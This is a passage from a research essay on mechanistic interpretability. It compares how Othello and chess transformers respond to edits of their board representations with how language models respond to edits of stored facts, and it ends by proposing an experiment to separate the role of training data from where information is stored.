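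The comparison therefore gives a reason why a transformer might share parts in one domain and not in another, but it does not show that language models store facts separately. Karvonen cautions that chess is a well-defined system without the complexity and ambiguity of natural language.

### Where board edits fail or only partly work

An edit to one layer often fades. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at layer 5, and the next layer restored its original colour because attention brought in unedited information from earlier moves. They got their best results by editing five layers in succession. In Karvonen's eight-layer chess model, single-layer edits succeeded between 7.7 and 85.5 percent of the time, depending on the layer.

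Edits can also come too late in the network to change the model's moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time in an eight-layer Othello model and found that edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect on the predicted moves, although probes could still read the board there almost perfectly. By then, too few layers remain to recompute the moves. Some two-hop questions may fail for a similar reason.

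Hazineh and colleagues also trained a one-layer model that made legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from its activations. Editing the board position encoded there did not change the model's moves as expected, so the model carried information about the board without using it.

Late in the game, the network may not rely only on its representation of the board to predict moves. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves in earlier layers than the correct board. Most squares are full by then, and the empty ones are increasingly likely to be legal, so the network may be able to use simpler cues. Yet edits to the board representation after move 30 still left only 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the representation still affects the final prediction. Late predictions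 are also less reliable. Cao and colleagues found that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises through the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58.

The chess edits have side effects. When Karvonen removed a pawn from C2, the positions of the other pawns became less distinct in the activations, and 8 percent of the moves after his edits were illegal on the edited board. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess model must become weaker as the list of moves gets longer, or the output stops being valid. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move, he found one that gave a legal move about 98 percent of the time. Much of the remaining failure in chess may therefore come from the size of the change rather than an inability to work out its consequences.

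## Whether game models and language models are being compared fairly

When researchers edit one disc in an Othello model's activations, its predicted moves change to match, but when they edit one fact in a language model's weights, its answers about what follows from that fact usually don't. The difference in training data may explain this, but the usual comparison also varies where the model holds the edited information.

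| | In activations, worked out from the input | In weights, learned in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game model | Board state: the disc on E4 is black | Rules of the game: a move must trap a disc |
| Language model | In-context facts: the prompt mentions that Hay was born in Showing | Stored facts: the training text mentioned it |

The usual comparison is between board states and stored facts, which are in different rows and columns of the table. It is fairer to compare entries in the same column, either board states with in-context facts or rules with stored facts.

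Rules and stored facts still aren't fully comparable, because a rule applies in every game while a fact about Hay concerns one person. The closest thing in Othello to a particular fact is a fact about the board's layout, such as that E4 lies between E3 and E5. The model has to learn this from the games too.

### Situations described in a prompt

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran something close to the Othello experiments on ordinary English. They used BART and T5, older language models with an encoder that turns the input text into vectors and a decoder that writes the continuation. In one task, the text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The model learns to predict the next instruction. The text never states the beakers' contents after each step, so the model has to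 work them out, as an Othello model does with the board.

Linear probes are far more accurate on Othello models than on language models. On language models, they identify a beaker's final contents correctly about 75 percent of the time, a modest gain over the 62.7 percent achieved by assuming that nothing has changed since the start. In a text adventure game, they were right about individual objects 95 to 97 percent of the time, but right about the whole situation only about half the time.

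The edit worked better than expected from the probe results. The researchers wrote two texts with the same starting beakers. In one, the first beaker was emptied at the end, and in the other, the second was. They then replaced the encoder's vectors for the second beaker in the first text with those from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but after the edit T5 wrote instructions consistent with both being empty 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7 percent, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent.

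When a text emptied one beaker, unedited T5 respected that 93 percent of the time in one case and 87 percent in the other. If those errors are independent, it would respect two empty beakers about 81 percent of the time, so even a perfect edit could be expected to score only about that high, and the actual edit came close. But emptying a beaker has the simple consequence that it can't be used, whereas in Othello, whether a flipped disc makes a move legal depends on the other discs in the line.

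Later work examines how a model keeps several in-context facts apart. If a prompt puts coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, the model shouldn't answer "stone" when asked about Box Z. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model adds a matching tag, or binding ID, to its vectors for "Box Z" and "coffee", and a different tag to those for "Box M" and "stone". When Feng and Steinhardt changed the activations so that both pairs had the same tag, the model had trouble telling the pairs apart. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traces the tags to a part of the activations that mainly encodes the order of the items, and reports that this part is crucial to binding.

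On this account, an in-context fact has reusable parts, since the vector for coffee can go with either box depending on its tag. That resembles compositional storage, except that the model builds it anew for each prompt. It also fits with how easily models reverse facts in their prompts. In the text adventures, the T5 probe could read a relation such as "the old key is in the chest" about as well from one of the two objects as from both. This result may not carry over to GPT-style models, which, unlike the encoders in BART and T5, don't let a word take in information from later words.

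There is also evidence that language models poorly track the situations their prompts describe. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave eight models puzzles made up of statements about how three people were seated in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined all the seats. The researchers then wrote pairs of prompts that allowed the same seatings and asked the models whether further statements could be true. GPT-4 answered consistently for only 21 percent of the pairs, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, for 53 percent.

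The scoring is strict, because a pair fails if there is a disagreement on any one of five further statements. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4 could have been consistent on about 73 percent of individual statements and still scored 21 percent. The models tested are also old, but they could reason in writing before answering, and an Othello model trained on random games is much more consistent about its board.

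Language models track situations less exactly than Othello models do, but editing their activations to change a described situation also changes what they later output about it. They also tend to follow a new fact better when it is in the prompt than when it is edited into their weights. Much of the usual contrast between game models and language models therefore seems to come from whether the information is held in activations or in weights, although nobody has measured both activation edits and weight edits on the same questions in a game model and a language model.

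### How an Othello model holds the rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that an Othello model probably doesn't have one reusable copy of each rule in its weights. They studied an eight-layer model and found many small rules that each cover a few squares. One amounts to "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may belong to the player about to move, and later layers then correct the mistake.

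Legal moves show the same arrangement. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns of discs that can make a move there legal, for a total of 1,036. For 75 percent of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detects the pattern or a small group of patterns for the same move. Disabling such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the neuron's own move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03 points.

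The figure for the other squares is what we would expect if nothing else changed, because probabilities must add up to 1 and 1.5 points shared among 59 squares is about 0.03 each. Disabling the check for one move therefore seems not to affect the checks for other moves, at least on average.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested this more carefully. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to describe its activity as a short list of conditions on the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. For each square, they then chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They disabled the neurons for one pattern and measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal, and in positions where only the other did.

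| Effect on the legal move | Pattern whose neurons they disabled | Other pattern, same square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |

The contrast in the last row was larger outside the middle of the board, at 7.7 against 0.8 percent. The model still usually recognised the move, so it must have other ways of doing so. The researchers also point to circuits that pass changes of colour from one move to the next and don't reduce to short rules. The neurons they found are only part of how the model plays, and some of the rest may be shared.

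One commenter on the 2024 post objects that a short program would look much the same from inside. A program that checks legal moves has a few loops, but when it runs, the processor performs a long series of local checks. If a network performs them all at once, the loops disappear and only the checks remain. This is a good reply to the claim that the model learned no algorithm, but it doesn't solve the problem of editing. Changing one check in the weights would leave the others unchanged, even if a single short rule describes them all.

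Another commenter doubts that a transformer could do much better. Which discs a move flips depends on the current colours, which depend on earlier flips. The model can't feed its finished board for one move back into the early layers for the next, and a game can have 60 moves while the model has eight layers. The same limit may force a language model to keep a second copy of a fact in later layers.

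The board state itself looks different, because the model apparently has only one linear copy of it at the end of layer 5. In the 2025 study, a linear probe read squares at that layer with 99.4 percent accuracy. When the researchers erased the directions the probe used and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33 percent, which is chance for three options. The successful edits changed this copy and left alone the many local checks that read it.

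Editing a rule in a game model would be the proper counterpart to editing a stored fact in a language model. No study appears to have changed a rule of Othello in a trained model's weights and then checked whether the new rule held across the whole board. The neuron experiments give some reason to expect that it would hold only for the lines the edit covered. If so, a game model would fail the same test that language models fail, despite training on millions of games that use the rule constantly.

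### The same game with different training data

Keeping the game and the location fixed helps show what the data contribute. Vafa and colleagues did this in 2024 with two Othello models that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random legal games and the other on championship games. Both models almost always predict a legal move in games like those they were trained on.

The test compares the continuations that a model allows, meaning those in which every move has a probability above 1 percent. Two move sequences that reach the same position should allow the same continuations, and the compression score is the share of positions for which they did. Different positions should eventually allow different continuations. Distinction recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. In a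 further test, the researchers replaced some of the model's moves with random legal ones as it played whole games.

| Measure | Championship games | Random games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, no replaced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
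| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The model scored zero on compression, but the test is strict enough that a model with a decent representation of the board could still score badly. A model of championship play should give very little probability to legal but terrible moves, and a small change can push one of them across the 1 percent threshold. One such change in 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a position.

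The results with replaced moves are harder to explain away. If 1 percent of moves are replaced, about 55 percent of 60-move games contain no replacement. The championship model finished 66 percent of its games legally, so it must have made an illegal move in roughly three quarters of the games that did contain one. Whatever information it has about the board is usually not enough to keep its play legal after an odd move.

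But the championship set is also far smaller than the random one. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of model on equal numbers of games, and with 20,000 games each, all seven made fewer illegal moves when the games came from championships. GPT-2 had an error rate of 17.7 percent on championship games and 26.8 percent on random ones. This shows that random games aren't simply easier to learn from. It doesn't show which games help a model learn the board better, because each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on, and people's moves are easier to predict.

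Training on human games does not rule out a readable board either, since linear probes could read one from Karvonen's chess models. However, Vafa and colleagues' other experiment shows that a readable state is a weaker result than consistent continuations.

That experiment also does more to separate the kind of data from the amount. The researchers trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, using three kinds of route:

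| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on the second kind of route was much larger than the first and had over ten times as many routes to train on, but it performed almost no better. The model trained on random walks performed much better than the second, though it was the same size and had only three times as many routes. This is probably because a driver on a shortest path never takes a needless turn, so the training data rarely shows where such a turn leads. Random walks include these turns all over the map.

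The models in both experiments hold the current state in activations, so the data must account for most of the difference between them. The small transformers learned to combine stored facts after dense two-hop training, which suggests that data also matter for facts stored in the weights. Whether information is stored in activations or weights therefore can't fully explain the contrast between games and language.

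### What a game model carries over to a new task

Board edits also get an easier test than fact edits. Researchers check board edits on the legal moves the model predicts, which training rewarded, but check fact edits on reversed and two-hop questions, which training may never have rewarded. A fairer comparison would test whether a game model can use its board representation for a task it wasn't trained on.

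Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on Othello relies on the board when it learns a new task. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two move sequences that reach the same board, and its labels for different boards should often differ. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for equal boards and 0.62 for different ones. The same network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

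Training on the game therefore made the model no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. It tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. Similarly, models fine-tuned to output the board often got some discs wrong but produced a board with the right legal moves.

But random labels may be an unfair test of whether a model represents the board as parts. Two positions that differ in one disc have nearly the same parts, so a model that represents each square would tend to give them similar labels, which lowers its score on the test. Positions with the same legal moves probably also share more discs, which could explain some of the confusion. The positions also came from the first ten moves of a narrow set of openings.

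Othello training helped a good deal when the new task depended on the board in a regular way. After fine-tuning to predict whether Black or White had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for the one without Othello training. On whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5 and 85.5 percent. The Othello-trained model therefore carries some information about the board to new tasks, but it's less clear that it carries the exact position.

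The same study tested whether a transformer trained on planetary orbits had learned a general law of gravity. The model predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. Learning to predict dense data accurately had not given it a single law it could apply to a related question. Fine-tuning may have been a poor way to extract the law, since the comparison that did recover it applied a much simpler method to the true positions, speeds and masses.

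### An experiment to separate data from location

One way to settle the matter would be to test the same kind of fact both when it is given in the context and when it is stored in the model's weights. Suppose each Othello game is played on a board with one blocked square, where nobody can play and which no line can cross. In the in-context version, every game begins by naming the blocked square, which is chosen afresh each time, so there is nothing to memorise. The stored version uses 1,000 numbered boards, each with a fixed blocked square. Each game begins with only the board's number, such as "Board 417", so the model must have learned in training that Board 417 is blocked at C4.

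Each version would have two training sets of equal size. In the dense one, all the games are random, so the blocked square affects legal moves along many different lines. In the sparse one, the text gives the blocked square just as often, but the researchers choose games in which it seldom matters. They then edit the blocked square from C4 to F5, in the activations for the in-context version and in the weights for the stored one. The two explanations predict different results:

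| Model | If only location matters | If only data matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-context, dense | Moves follow the edit | Moves follow the edit |
| In-context, sparse | Moves follow the edit | Moves don't follow |
| Stored, dense | Moves don't follow | Moves follow the edit |
| Stored, sparse | Moves don't follow | Moves don't follow |

If both factors matter, the in-context dense model should do best and the stored sparse model worst. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) tests board edits under several versions of Othello's rules and marks the squares whose legality an edit should change. The same marking would work here, with a separate score for the squares whose legality should not change.

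Weight edits might fail because the editing methods are bad. To check, researchers could edit the activations of the stored models just after "Board 417" has triggered recall of C4. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a suitable method, which it uses for binding IDs. Here, researchers would subtract the average vector for boards blocked at C4 and add the average for boards blocked at F5, computing the averages on half of the boards and testing on the other half. If this works and the weight edit doesn't, the model can use a changed fact once it has recalled it, and the problem is in writing the change into the weights.

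A sparse model is useful for testing the edit only if it can play around its blocked square beforehand. The researchers would have to gradually reduce how often the square matters, and stop while the unedited model still plays legally.

The rules need a separate test. *MetaOthello* (2026) introduces a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. It differs from ordinary Othello only when a line has three or more trapped discs, so the correct result of changing the rule is known for every position. Researchers could fine-tune an ordinary Othello model on the new rule using captures along rows, then test captures along columns and diagonals. Sorting illegal moves by the rule they break, as Cao and colleagues do, would show whether fine-tuning had damaged other rules, such as the one against playing on an occupied square. The model has a shared rule if the change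 spreads to columns and diagonals. If the change stays in the rows, the model stores the rule in separate pieces despite dense training on a perfectly regular game.
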